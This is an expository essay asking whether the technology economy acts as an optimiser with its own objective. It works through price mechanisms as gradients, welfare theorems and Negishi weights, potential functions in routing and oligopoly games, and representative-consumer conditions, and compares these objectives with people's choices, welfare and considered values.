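# Whether the technology economy acts as an optimiser with its own objective, and how that objective relates to individual human values

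## The claim, and what would make it true

The technology economy is the system of firms, investors, markets, research laboratories and surrounding institutions that produces goods and new technology. Nobody runs it as a whole. Firms seek profits, investors seek returns and households look after their own affairs, yet together they tend to lower costs, increase output and replace old devices with new ones. Writers in economics, philosophy and the literature on the long-term future have concluded that the system behaves like an optimisation process, pushing the world towards a goal that nobody chose and that only loosely matches what people value.

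The claim has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that the combined actions of many people have a direction that none of them chose. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda for machine learning, gives climate change as an example. Scientists and engineers set out to modernise the world and hastened a warming that neither they nor their societies wanted. This is system-level misalignment, in which a system produces outcomes that most people in it would reject, even though each of them acts reasonably or as instructed.

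The strong form is that the economy has a utility function of its own, meaning a numerical ranking of outcomes, and consistently moves towards higher-ranked ones. Few people would dispute the weak form, but the strong form can be false even when the weak form is true. Suppose an economy moves from arrangement A to B, from B to C, and from C back to A. Each move may have a good local cause, but no ranking can place B above A, C above B and A above C.

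### Where the claim comes from

The boldest versions are the philosopher Nick Land's, in which capital has ends of its own, and the essayist Scott Alexander's thought experiment of an automated economy that runs on without people. An older, more cautious version comes from Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things). In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950, revised 1954), he argued that an organisation which uses people as cogs and levers is a machine, even though its parts are human. He counted bureaus, laboratories, armies and corporations among these "machines of flesh and blood". He feared that they would carry out instructions too literally, and compared them to the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, a charm that grants wishes exactly as worded, with disastrous consequences. But someone still gives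 Wiener's machine its instructions, so the failure he feared is different from an economy pursuing a goal that nobody set.

In his 2012 public lecture *Planetary Optimization and Advanced General Intelligences*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-creator of Skype, looked at optimisation across the planet rather than just within organisations. He described an "intelligence stairway" that starts with evolution, a set of competing processes that have optimised for the fitness of self-replicators for about four billion years. Humans come next, because their technology gave them more power to optimise than evolution had, and computers smarter than their makers might follow. The lecture's abstract attributes the human step to "humans, through technology" and does not describe firms or markets as having a separate goal.

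The version of Tallinn's thought that concerns corporations is less well documented. In *Jaan Tallinn on Avoiding Civilizational Pitfalls and Surviving the 21st Century*, a 2021 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, the host, Lucas Perry, recalled Tallinn saying that the most dangerous things are non-human optimisers, like corporations, but added that Tallinn might have been quoting someone else. Tallinn neither confirmed nor disputed the remark and went on to talk about coordination.

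Hendrycks and colleagues come closer to naming the objective. They grant that many companies improve human welfare, and they list some that have cleared rainforests or lied about cigarettes. But they argue that even if corporations absorbed all the harms they now impose on outsiders, the larger system would still not fully match human values, because its overall activity "can be viewed as approximating material wealth maximization". For this they cite a 1979 article in which the legal scholar Richard Posner defends wealth maximisation as a standard for judging law, which he considered better than utilitarianism. Whether economies in fact maximise wealth is a separate question, so their description is suggestive but still needs an argument. Posner's notion of wealth is also broader than the GDP per head they turn to a few lines later, because it includes anything people would pay for, whether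 or not it has a price.

The argument is easier to make for a single firm. *Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) treats a corporation as maximising profit under constraints that society provides as laws. A factory that earns £10 on every tonne it makes and may legally make 100 tonnes earns the most by making exactly 100. Similarly, in any problem where the objective and the constraints are all linear, if there is a finite best value, some corner of the permitted region attains it. LaCroix and Bengio therefore expect firms to end up on the border of what is legal. They propose checking whether removing a law would let the firm earn more, and they read corporate lobbying as strong evidence that it often would.

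They concede that the result is not general. If the factory's costs climb steeply enough, its best output may be 60 tonnes, and the limit makes no difference. The argument also does not carry over from firms to the economy they make up. Two firms in a price war can each choose the best available reply to the other while their joint profit falls, so an economy of profit-maximisers need not maximise total profit or anything else.

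### What counts as optimisation

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without requiring a mind or a designer. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, called the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. For example, a marble placed anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom, and rolls back if flicked. The bottom is the target and the inside of the bowl is the basin, which ends at the rim because a marble placed beyond it rolls somewhere else. Many systems don't meet this definition. Moving one ball on a busy billiard table changes where the balls come to rest, and a satellite that is nudged stays in its new orbit.

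Suppose a carmaker buys all its seats from one factory, and the factory burns down. The carmaker offers other suppliers more money for seats. A rival seat factory adds a night shift, and a firm that makes office chairs retools. Some weeks later, the carmaker is producing cars with seats again. The new arrangement may look nothing like the old one, but the system has returned to the small set of configurations in which the carmaker gets seats at a price it can afford. This ability to recover also has limits. If the fire had destroyed the only plant in the world able to make some part, or the carmaker had gone bankrupt while it waited, the supply would not have recovered.

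The recovery test distinguishes targets from by-products, which the weak form of the claim does not. Nobody chose the soot from the seat factory's furnace either. But if a clean furnace that costs less comes on the market, the soot disappears and nothing acts to restore it, which makes it a by-product rather than a target.

Flint's definition does not quite fit a whole economy, because a growing economy has no final state to settle into. He meets the same difficulty with a person who works to make money, since a bank balance has no upper limit, and he allows a continuous gradient in place of a fixed end point. In that example he counts the person and the entire surrounding economy as one optimising system, but the target is the person's high bank balance. An economy can evidently be part of millions of such systems at once without having a target of its own. Flint also denies that we must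 be able to identify the part that does the optimising. A tree can regrow from its stump although no organ directs its growth, and asking which part of the economy is the optimiser may be as misguided as asking which part of the tree is.

For the strength of the push, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence and rationality, proposed a measure in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Rank every possible outcome by some preference ordering. Let N be the number of possible outcomes and n the number that rank at least as high as the one that occurred. Then

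optimisation power in bits = log₂(N / n).

Suppose the carmaker has five orders to place, and any of sixteen suppliers could take each one. That makes 16⁵ possible arrangements, or 2²⁰, a little over a million. If the market arrives at the single cheapest arrangement, it has exerted 20 bits of optimisation with respect to cost. If 1,024 arrangements, including the one it arrives at, cost no more than that one, the figure is 10 bits. But if we rank the same arrangement by how far the workers must travel, perhaps half of all arrangements do as well or better, which gives 1 bit. The number of bits depends on the ranking as well as the outcome, and an observer has to supply the ranking.

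This allows cheating, because any outcome ranks first under some ordering. If we flip a coin thirty times and then invent a preference for the exact sequence that came up, the coin appears to have exerted 30 bits of optimisation. Yudkowsky therefore requires that stating the goal and the system's power shorten the total description of what happens. A preference for one arbitrary sequence takes about 30 bits to state, so it saves nothing. He also requires that no better description be available that avoids talk of goals. A coin that always lands heads does not "want" heads, because "it always lands heads" is a better description and doesn't mention a goal.

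The supply chain does better than the coin on both counts. An outsider could have forecast that seats would arrive, but not the phone calls, the night shift or the office-chair firm. By Yudkowsky's criteria, talk of optimisation is most useful when the outcome is predictable but the route to it is hard to predict. He accepts that nobody can calculate exact figures for optimisation in most real problems. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several proposed measures, shows one reason why. The calculation assumes a default distribution, which is the spread of outcomes to expect if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. It is unclear what the default should be for an economy. Almost any market looks like a powerful optimiser compared with choosing suppliers at random, but it may not compared with a competent purchasing department.

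### Agents, selection and as-if goals

The word "optimiser" covers several superficially similar kinds of system. Some are agents, which represent a goal and act on it. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit, in *Group agency* (2011), argue that companies, churches and states can be genuine agents over and above their members. Under their test, as *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) sets it out, an agent needs representational states, such as beliefs; motivational states, such as desires or preferences; and a capacity to process both and act on them. The test concerns what these states do, so a firm can pass without having feelings. A firm plausibly passes if it keeps accounts, adopts a profit target and has a board that revises the plan when sales fall short. So does a state with a statistics office, a budget and a cabinet.

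A market does not obviously meet List and Pettit's conditions for agency. Prices respond to scarcity, and a generous reader could count them as representations. A motivational state is much harder to find. Traders have aims, but sellers want high prices and buyers want low ones, and no procedure combines these aims into a ranking of outcomes on which the market as a whole then acts. The company that owns a stock exchange may well be an agent in List and Pettit's sense, but that would not make the pattern of trading on the exchange an agent.

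Selection can produce results that look purposeful even when nothing in the process represents a goal. Suppose the bakers in a town set their prices by superstition, and those whose prices don't cover their costs go out of business. After ten years, the remaining bakeries charge enough to cover their costs only because the unprofitable ones have closed, even though no baker aimed at this.

An observer may also attribute a goal to a system for convenience. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the intentional stance, in which one predicts what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer does well to assume that it is trying to win, whatever goes on in its circuits. Economists often work with an as-if objective, a function whose maximisation would reproduce a system's behaviour even though nothing in the system represents or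 pursues it. The marble, for example, moves as if to minimise its height. An as-if objective can be an excellent tool for prediction, but its success is not evidence that anything inside the system resembles a desire.

A single firm can fit all of these descriptions, which is partly why writers switch between them. They differ in what it takes to change the result. Argument may change a board's mind. It does little against selection, because a baker who starts charging less than cost soon goes out of business, leaving the others. To change where the marble settles, someone has to reshape the bowl.

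### What people buy, what is good for them, what they endorse

Claiming that the economy's objective differs from what people value also requires an account of what they value. Economists traditionally start from revealed preference, meaning the preferences they infer from what a person buys, clicks on or spends time on. Welfare is how well the person's life goes, and individual values are what the person would endorse on reflection.

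A woman has two free hours in the evening. She can watch short videos on her phone, go to bed early, or sit with her father, who is ill and difficult company. She watches the videos nearly every night, so they rank first by revealed preference. She would feel and function best if she slept, so sleep ranks first by welfare. When she thinks calmly about how she wants to have lived this year, she puts her father first, even though she knows the visits exhaust her. A platform that maximises watch time gives her more of what she chooses and less of the other two. Hendrycks and colleagues describe real platforms that maximised clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment and unintentionally addicted many users and lowered their wellbeing. They treat the objectives that people would endorse after deliberation as a further problem, which better measurement of wellbeing would not solve.

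Each of these standards has problems. Choices depend on income and on what is for sale, and welfare is hard to measure. Considered values are the most hypothetical, because people rarely do the reflection they require and two honest attempts at it might reach different conclusions. A critic who appeals to them therefore has more to prove than one who can show that customers are unhappy. Evidence about one standard also does not settle another. A proof that markets satisfy preferences does not show whether growth makes people happier, and evidence on happiness does not establish what people would endorse.

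The mechanisms that might do the optimising are prices, competitive selection among firms and investors, the direction of innovation, measured targets, and human labour and spending. Each needs to be assessed separately, because one might be an optimiser without being a problem, if it steers strongly towards something people want, while another might do damage without steering at all, as a furnace does when it produces soot. The assessment should establish whether the mechanism steers outcomes, bringing the system back after a disturbance, whether it steers towards one thing, and whether that thing differs from what individuals value, judged by their choices, their welfare or their considered values.

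## How prices steer production towards what buyers will pay for

The carmaker whose seat factory burned down replaced the lost supply by offering more money for seats. Something similar but less dramatic happens whenever buyers want more of a product than firms are making.

Suppose an economy has 100 hours of labour a day, and one hour makes either one dose of medicine or one game. Workers earn £1 an hour. Buyers spend £27 a day on medicine and £73 on games, whatever the prices. If firms start by making 50 of each, medicine sells for 54p a dose (£27 divided by 50) and games sell for £1.46. A medicine firm then loses 46p on every hour of labour it pays for, and a games firm gains 46p. Some medicine firms lay workers off, and games firms hire them. At 40 doses and 60 games, the prices are about 68p and £1.22, so workers keep moving from medicine to games. They stop at 27 doses and 73 games,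 when both products sell for £1 and no firm gains by switching. If a government ordered firms to make 50 of each for a month and then withdrew the order, output would return to 27 and 73, so this economy passes the recovery test.

Prices redirect materials in the same way. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) imagined that tin had become scarcer, either because someone had found a new use for it or because a source of supply had been lost. The price of tin rises, and users who can manage with less of it turn to substitutes. That makes the substitutes scarcer, so their users economise too. Hardly any of these people know why tin became scarce, and they don't need to. Hayek conceded that such adjustments are probably never perfect. He claimed only that tens of thousands of people "move in the right direction", not that they reach the best possible arrangement.

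### Prices as slopes

A walker in thick fog can climb a hill by feeling which way the ground rises and stepping that way. The gradient is the mathematical name for the direction and steepness of the slope. In the medicine economy, the hill is

W = 27 ln(m) + 73 ln(g),

where m is the number of doses, g the number of games and ln the natural logarithm. The slope of W with respect to medicine is 27/m, which is exactly the price of medicine. The slope with respect to games is 73/g, the price of games. At 50 of each, moving a little labour from medicine to games raises W at a rate of 1.46 − 0.54 = 0.92 per hour moved. An owner who chases the higher price is walking uphill on W without ever having heard of it. This is more than a quirk of the example. Goeree (2022), in *The Economy's Potential*, proves that in an economy where people trade fixed stocks of goods, equilibrium prices are the gradient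 of a weighted sum of everyone's utilities.

Most firms sell to other firms, so prices also have to convey what final buyers will pay to firms further up the supply chain. *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop*, an essay by John Wentworth, describes a chain in which one company turns natural gas into ethylene, a second turns ethylene into plastic and a third moulds the plastic into food boxes. Suppose boxes sell for 50p and one more unit of plastic makes four boxes, so plastic is worth £2 a unit. If one more unit of ethylene makes half a unit of plastic, ethylene is worth £1, and if one more unit of gas makes half a unit of ethylene, gas is worth 50p. The price of each input is the price of its product multiplied by how much product one more unit of the input makes. This is the chain rule of calculus, and programmers use the same calculation, called backpropagation, to work out how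 each part of a neural network affects its output. The match is exact only in equilibrium, and only if no company is large enough to move prices by itself. Wentworth describes a market out of equilibrium as an unusual form of gradient descent that uses local information.

For one kind of market, the resemblance is a mathematical identity. Nan, Gao and Kroer (2024), in *On the Convergence of Tâtonnement for Linear Fisher Markets*, study buyers with fixed budgets who compete for fixed supplies. Tâtonnement, French for "groping", is the rule

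new price = old price + η × (demand − supply),

where η is a small step size. Following this rule is the same as stepping downhill on a function of prices whose lowest point is the market equilibrium. That function is the dual, or companion problem, of maximising the sum of each buyer's budget times the logarithm of that buyer's utility. The prices do not always settle completely. When each buyer's utility simply adds up the value of the items, a tiny price change can send a buyer's whole budget from one item to another. Nan and colleagues prove that prices then move quickly into a small region around the equilibrium, which shrinks as the steps get smaller, and they give an example in which prices go on cycling inside it. In this model the hill stays put because the budgets do. In a real economy, a change in prices also changes people's incomes.

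### Kantorovich's result without human producers

In May 1939 the Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich presented his solution to a problem about cutting plywood, which became the basis of his later work in economics (Gardner, 1990). He developed linear programming, a method for finding the best plan when the objective and the constraints are all linear. He also found that an optimal plan comes with a set of prices at which separate producers, each seeking only its own profit, would have no reason to depart from the plan.

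The computer scientist David McAllester (2026), in *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, restates this result for an economy in which people consume but take no part in production or management. It has commodities, numbered i, and processes, numbered k, that turn some commodities into others. Process k runs at a rate z_k. Nature supplies an endowment of some commodities, such as land. The net output of commodity i is

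x_i = endowment_i + Σ_k z_k × (output_{k,i} − input_{k,i}),

where the bracket is what process k adds to the supply of i, less what it uses up, when it runs at a rate of one. No x_i may be negative, because the processes cannot use more of anything than there is. A commodity whose x_i is zero is internal, which means that other processes use up all of it and none reaches consumers. The rest go on sale, at prices that make consumers buy exactly the amount on offer. The aim is to maximise consumption weighted by these prices.

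Internal commodities have no consumer price, so the theorem gives them shadow prices, which measure how much the final output would gain from a little more of each. A plan is optimal here if no small permitted change would raise the value of consumption at current prices. This is true if and only if there are shadow prices at which every active process breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

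Suppose nature supplies 300 kg of copper a day. One process presses 2 kg of copper into a lamp body, and another combines a body with 1 kg more copper to make a lamp, which sells for £30. The economy makes 100 lamps a day. The shadow prices are £10 for a kilogram of copper and £20 for a body. Pressing a body costs £20 and yields something worth £20, and finishing a lamp costs £20 + £10 and yields £30. Both processes therefore break even, and the £3,000 that consumers spend each day goes to whoever owns the copper. Now someone invents a way to press a body from 1 kg. At the existing prices, this would cost £10 and earn £20. Because an unused process could make a profit, the old plan is no longer optimal. A planner with the full table of processes would switch to the new press, and so would a profit-seeker who looked only at those two prices.

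McAllester calls this a static condition. It identifies a plan that no small change would improve, but doesn't show that an economy will reach it, and he notes that the plan may be a saddle point or even a local minimum. Prices also change as output does. With the new press, the economy can make 150 lamps, and if consumers will buy that many only at £20 each, total spending is still £3,000. People have 50% more lamps, but price-weighted output has not risen, so it is a poor candidate for what the economy increases. Current prices indicate which small change is an improvement, but they have to be measured again after that change. McAllester says any real procedure would have to do this repeatedly.

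The condition also ignores demand for goods that are not on sale, because McAllester sets their consumer price to zero. If people would pay £50 for a kettle made from 1 kg of copper but nobody has ever sold one, the lamp economy still satisfies the condition. He acknowledges that selling such a good might improve on a plan that satisfies the condition.

Planning and competition are equivalent in that they would reach the same outcome, but this leaves open how hard that outcome is to reach. In *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012), the statistician Cosma Shalizi cites an estimate that the Soviet Union made 12 million distinct products in 1983. Even if a computer could solve a problem with 12 million variables in one second, it would need roughly a thousand years if the plan also had to distinguish a thousand places of delivery. As far as anyone knows, finding the right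 prices is just as hard as finding the right plan. People trading in pairs can get close to an equilibrium much faster than any known central method, but which equilibrium they reach depends on the order in which they trade, so the outcome is somewhat harder to know in advance.

### What the first welfare theorem guarantees

A competitive equilibrium is a set of prices at which every buyer has the best bundle of goods they can afford, every firm makes as much profit as it can, and supply equals demand. According to the first welfare theorem, such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient, meaning no feasible change would make one person better off, by their own preferences, without making someone else worse off.

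To prove this, suppose some other feasible arrangement made Ann better off and nobody worse off. At current prices, Ann's new bundle must cost more than her income, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least their income, because otherwise they could have bought it and spent the money left over to make themselves better off. The new arrangement would then cost more than everyone's combined income. But firms already make as much profit as they can, so no feasible output is worth more than total income, and no such arrangement exists.

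In *The Market's Social Welfare Function*, DeLong (2003) lists the conditions for efficiency: no externalities (costs or benefits to people outside the transaction), returns to scale that do not increase, adequate information about the goods, and no market power. If smoke from the medicine plant makes its neighbours ill, no price includes their loss and the proof fails. Shalizi points out that increasing returns are very common, because anything with a fixed cost has them. He gives software as an example. The first copy of a program takes months of work and the next costs almost nothing, so a competitive price equal to the cost of one more copy would never repay the programmers. The seller needs some power over the price to stay in business. The theorem therefore fits a wheat market better than it fits much of the technology economy.

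Even when its conditions hold, the theorem doesn't guarantee much, because the result would be Pareto efficient even if Ann owned every hour of labour and everyone else had nothing.

### Whose preferences count, and for how much

There are usually a great many efficient arrangements. Negishi (1960), in *Welfare Economics and Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy*, characterised the one that a competitive market reaches. Provided that utility functions are concave (so that marginal utility does not increase), returns to scale do not increase and everyone has some income, a competitive equilibrium maximises

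α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ,

where U is a person's utility and the weight α is one divided by that person's marginal utility of income, which is the extra utility they would get from one more pound.

DeLong explains this by noting that if the weighted sum of utilities is at its maximum, moving a pound's worth of some good from Ben to Ann cannot change it. Suppose a pound's worth adds nine times as much to Ben's utility as to Ann's. The loss and the gain cancel only if Ann's utility has nine times the weight of Ben's.

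This explains the 27 and the 73. Suppose Ann owns 90 of the 100 hours of labour, in the sense that she receives the income from them, and Ben owns 10. Ann gives 20% of her spending to medicine and Ben gives 90%. Their utilities are

Ann: 0.2 ln(medicine) + 0.8 ln(games)

Ben: 0.9 ln(medicine) + 0.1 ln(games).

With logarithmic utility of this kind, the marginal utility of income is one divided by income, so the weights are the incomes, 90 and 10. Medicine gets 90 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.9 = 27 hours, and games get the other 73. If the two people counted equally, medicine would get 100 × (0.2 + 0.9)/2 = 55 hours.

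| | Ann's medicine and games | Ben's medicine and games | Total medicine and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 18 and 72 | 9 and 1 | 27 and 73 |
| Equal weights | 10 and 40 | 45 and 5 | 55 and 45 |

Prices steer production strongly, but the mix of goods they steer it towards depends on who owns what, not on any built-in bias towards games. If Ann gave Ben 40 of her hours, so that each had 50, the same profit-seeking firms would make 55 doses and 45 games. The second welfare theorem generalises this: given convexity (roughly, that returns do not increase and people like variety), a market can reach any efficient arrangement from a suitable starting distribution. But the price mechanism neither brings about that distribution nor restores it after a shock. If Ann instead lost 30 hours to Ben in a lawsuit, output would move to 48 doses and 52 games and stay there.

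Negishi's function is an as-if objective. An observer who sees any efficient outcome can usually find weights to match it, so the function could be fitted after the fact, like a preference invented to fit thirty coin flips. The medicine economy avoids this problem because its incomes and tastes are known beforehand and predict the output. But in general, incomes depend on prices, so the weights are determined together with the equilibrium they are supposed to explain. Whether one function can describe a whole economy as prices and incomes shift is a separate question.

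### Consumers in charge

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises held that consumers, rather than capitalists or entrepreneurs, decide what an economy produces. He wrote that "with every penny spent the consumers determine the direction of all production processes" (quoted in Murphey, 1999, *Do Market Economies Allocate Resources Optimally?*).

The medicine economy largely supports his view. Every term in the function that the market maximises comes from Ann's or Ben's preferences, and the firms add no goal of their own. If Ann came to care more about medicine, firms would produce more of it. If the economy does have an alien objective, it must come from something other than competitive prices, perhaps market power or the way firms shape what people want.

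Mises went further and argued that competition satisfies consumers as well as circumstances allow. Murphey, who favours free markets, thinks this is a fallacy because consumers as a group have no mind with which to judge an allocation best. A shopper judges what is best for herself and gives no thought to the allocation as a whole. If she did, she would probably disapprove of parts of it, possibly including some of her own purchases. Murphey defends the market's allocation because free exchange produced it, without claiming that it is optimal. His objection doesn't dispute that prices steer production towards what people buy, but it does show that Mises gave no argument connecting what people buy to what they would endorse.

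Mises's pennies are also unequally distributed, so a person with nine times the money has nine times the say in what gets produced. McAllester makes the same comparison between buying and voting, and admits that the needs of the poor may deserve more weight than those of the rich, but then sets fairness aside to focus on the mathematics.

### Can the market's weights be defended?

A defender of markets can reply that the weights are an artefact of how we scale each person's utility. Multiplying Ann's utility function by nine changes nothing in her behaviour, but it makes her marginal utility of income nine times as large, so her weight falls from 90 to 10 and she and Ben count equally. A critic who says that the market favours Ann needs a common scale for the two utilities, and many economists deny that there is one. But without a common scale, nobody can claim that the market maximises total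 welfare either, only that its outcome is Pareto efficient.

Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, think that different people's utilities can be measured on a common scale. People cannot detect very small differences, such as one more grain of sugar in coffee. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed that the smallest improvement a person can notice should count the same for everybody. A starving person notices ten cents' worth of bread, whereas someone who spends $500 a day is unlikely to notice another dollar. Argenziano and Gilboa support the proposal with a theorem. If society prefers a change in only one person's goods exactly when that person notices an improvement, then it must rank allocations by adding up utilities measured in noticeable steps, at least when it compares allocations that lie a whole number of steps apart for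 each person. They call this "one person one vote".

The market's weights look quite different on this scale. By Weber's law, a regularity from experimental psychology, the smallest change a person notices is proportional to the amount they already have, which leads to logarithmic utility. If people are equally sensitive to at least one good, the market's weight for each person is proportional to how much of that good they have. When that good is savings, the weight is proportional to wealth, or "one dollar, one vote". Argenziano and Gilboa criticise the market for leaving the initial distribution in place. They don't blame trade for these weights, because trade is only a search for improvements on that distribution.

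Negishi's weights have a practical use in climate economics. A model that counted every region equally would recommend large immediate transfers from rich countries to poor ones, whatever the climate was doing, so some modellers use weights that take existing inequality as given. This is a reasonable way to isolate one policy question, but it doesn't show that the inequality is just. Edgeworth's rule, which gives every noticeable step equal weight, has problems too. A wine expert can detect many differences between a fine bottle and a poor one, so the rule gives the expert the fine bottle, even if the other person never had the chance to learn. But rejecting Edgeworth's rule doesn't make wealth the right weight. Defending the market's weights requires an argument about how people came by their money, which utilitarianism does not supply.

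### Those who cannot pay

Negishi's proof assumes that everyone has a positive income. Goeree shows that as a person's income falls towards zero, the marginal utility of income grows without limit, so the person's weight shrinks to zero. If a third person, Cal, who owns no hours and wants only medicine, joins the medicine economy, the market still makes 27 doses and 73 games. Equal weights for all three people would instead lead to 70 doses and 30 games.

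Animals and people not yet born are in Cal's position. Future generations have some influence, because an investor may keep a forest to sell them the timber, but only over things that someone can own now and sell later. Otherwise, both groups depend on the tastes of people who have money. A hen gets more space if enough customers will pay extra for the eggs. If machines replaced all human labour, nobody would earn a wage, and people without property could also end up like Cal. McAllester says market prices would better reflect human values if every consumer had the same basic income. In the lamp economy, that would mean dividing up the £3,000 a day that goes to the owners of the copper.

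## Whether a whole economy has one objective function

In the medicine economy, firms that chased profit increased a function built from Ann's and Ben's preferences, but selfish choices can also optimise a function that nobody cares about. *Routing Games* (Roughgarden, 2007) starts with an example that goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads run from a suburb to a city. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers uses it, so it takes half an hour if half of them do. As long as anyone is on the wide road, the narrow one is faster, so drivers keep switching until all of them are on the narrow road and the trip takes everyone an hour. If they split evenly instead, half would take an hour and half would take thirty minutes, for an average of 45 minutes.

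The average journey time is

T = x² + 1 − x,

which is lowest when x is ½. The drivers behave as if they were minimising a different function,

Φ = x²/2 + 1 − x,

which is lowest when x is 1. The slope of Φ is x − 1, the time on the narrow road minus the time on the wide one, so Φ falls whenever a driver saves time by switching. The slope of T is 2x − 1. The extra x is the delay that one more driver on the narrow road causes for the drivers already there, and the driver who switches ignores it.

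Φ is a potential function, which means it improves whenever any one participant makes a change that benefits that participant. Here, improving means falling, because drivers want shorter delays. The traffic also passes the recovery test, because if the police close the narrow road for a morning, the drivers all return to it when it reopens. But no driver has any reason to want Φ to be low.

Φ can even improve while everyone's journey gets longer. In a network known as Braess's paradox, drivers choose between two routes, each with one stretch that always takes an hour and one that takes x hours, where x is the share of drivers using it. They split evenly, and the trip takes an hour and a half. The government then builds a link between the midpoints of the two routes that takes no time to cross. All the drivers now use both variable stretches and avoid the one-hour stretches, so the trip takes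 two hours. Nobody gains by going back to an old route alone, because that would also take two hours. Φ has fallen from 1.25 to 1, even though every trip takes half an hour longer.

The price of anarchy is the total travel time when everyone chooses selfishly, divided by the lowest total that any arrangement could achieve. Both examples give 4/3. *The Price of Anarchy in Routing Games as a Function of the Demand* (2019) traces the term to Papadimitriou and credits Roughgarden and Tardos with a proof that 4/3 is the highest possible ratio when the delay on every road is a straight-line function of its traffic. Roughgarden gives a simple argument for a looser bound of 2. With straight-line delays, total travel time is always between Φ and 2Φ, so when drivers minimise Φ, their total time is at most twice the lowest possible.

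An optimiser with the wrong objective can therefore do fairly little harm, depending on the circumstances. According to *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012), the loss on Pigou's roads is zero when traffic is at most half that in the example, and it fades again as traffic grows far beyond that level. The loss is much greater when delays rise steeply with traffic. If the narrow road took x¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers would still all use it and take an hour, but moving about a fifth of them to the wide road would cut the average to 17 minutes. As the exponent rises, the price of anarchy grows without limit.

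### What two competing firms maximise

In *What Does an Oligopoly Maximize?*, Slade (1994) asked a similar question about industries with only a few firms. A monopolist maximises its own profit, while a competitive industry behaves as if someone were maximising social welfare, even though each firm pursues its own profit. Slade derived necessary and sufficient conditions for firms between these extremes to behave as if they were maximising a single "fictitious" function.

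Suppose two firms sell the same mineral water, which costs them nothing to produce. If they sell q₁ and q₂ crates, a total of Q, the price is 12 − Q pounds a crate. The first firm's profit is q₁(12 − q₁ − q₂), so producing slightly more changes its profit at a rate of 12 − 2q₁ − q₂. The function

F = 12(q₁ + q₂) − q₁² − q₂² − q₁q₂

has exactly the same slope with respect to q₁, and its slope with respect to q₂ matches the second firm's incentive in the same way. Each firm therefore climbs F while looking only at its own profit. They stop at the top, where each makes 4 crates.

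| Total output, split equally | Joint profit | Total surplus | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 54 | 45 |
| 8 | 32 | 64 | 48 |
| 12 | 0 | 72 | 36 |

Total surplus, the combined gain to buyers and owners, is the most that buyers would have paid for the water, since making it costs nothing. The owners' combined profit is highest at 6 crates, and total surplus is highest at 12. The industry makes 8, which maximises neither. If a strike shuts the first firm, the second raises its output from 4 to 6. When the first firm reopens, it makes 3, the second cuts back to 4.5, the first rises to 3.75, and they move step by step back to 4 each.

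F also changes with the number of firms. For n equal firms it is

12Q − ½(1 + 1/n)Q².

With one firm, the industry behaves as if it were maximising profit. As the number of firms grows, the function it behaves as if it were maximising approaches total surplus. Five firms would make 10 crates in total, and eleven would make 11. A merger can therefore change this function, even though every owner still wants profit.

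Slade also found that an equilibrium that is not a maximum of the fictitious function F is generally unstable. Firms might stay there for a while, but after a small disturbance they would move away. This supports reading F as more than a curve fitted to one outcome, because F distinguishes the outcomes the industry would return to from those it would not.

### When such a function exists

A potential summarises the preferences of all the players in a single objective function (Ewerhart, 2020). In 1996, Monderer and Shapley set out the general conditions under which one exists. For firms choosing quantities, the condition is that an extra crate from the second firm changes the first firm's incentive to produce by exactly as much as an extra crate from the first changes the second's. In the water industry, both effects are −1.

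Equivalently, the gains and losses of whichever firm moves must add up to zero over any round trip. If neither firm is producing at first, the first firm gains £11 by making one crate, and the second then gains £10 by making one. The first then stops and loses £10, and the second stops and loses £11. The total is zero, just as a walker who returns to the starting point has climbed as far as they have descended. If any round trip gave a different total, the firms could not be moving on a hill of this kind.

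A looser kind of potential, called an ordinal potential, has to rise whenever the mover gains, but not by the same amount. Even an ordinal potential may not exist. Suppose a fashion house wants its coats to stand out and a cheaper brand wants to copy them. The house starts with red coats and the brand with blue ones. The brand switches to red, the house switches to blue, the brand switches back to blue, and the house switches back to red. Both are now making the colours they started with. Each firm gained every time it moved, so an ordinal potential would have to rise at every step and still end at its starting value, which is impossible.

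Traffic can also cycle like this. Roughgarden proves that a potential function exists whenever every driver controls the same amount of traffic. But he also describes a small network with two users, one of whom has twice as much traffic as the other. Whatever routes they take, one of them can save time by switching, and their best replies cycle through the same four arrangements forever. In an economy, large and small firms, suppliers and customers, and inventors and imitators all affect each other unequally, so an exact match between every pair of cross-effects would be a remarkable coincidence. An ordinal potential doesn't require that match, but it can't exist if there are any cycles like the one between the fashion house and its imitator.

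### One buyer to represent everybody

A single function for the whole economy would also have to cover households. Economists have asked whether total demand could have come from a representative consumer, an imaginary buyer whose choices match those of the whole population. If it could, one utility function would summarise everything households do in markets.

If income can be distributed in any way, this requires that moving a pound from one person to another leave the total demand for every good unchanged (Jerison 1997, *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers*). Everyone, rich or poor, must therefore spend an extra pound in the same way. The economist W. M. Gorman published this condition in 1953. Ann and Ben violate it, because she spends 20p of an extra pound on medicine and he spends 90p. Jerison calls the populations that satisfy it "extremely implausible".

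A representative can also exist if each person's share of total income is fixed and how people divide their spending depends on prices but not on how rich they are. The medicine economy met these conditions, so a single function, 27 ln(m) + 73 ln(g), could describe it. But the income shares must stay the same when prices change, and in a real economy a rise in the price of oil makes the owners of oil richer. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, thinks that few economists would find either set of conditions plausible.

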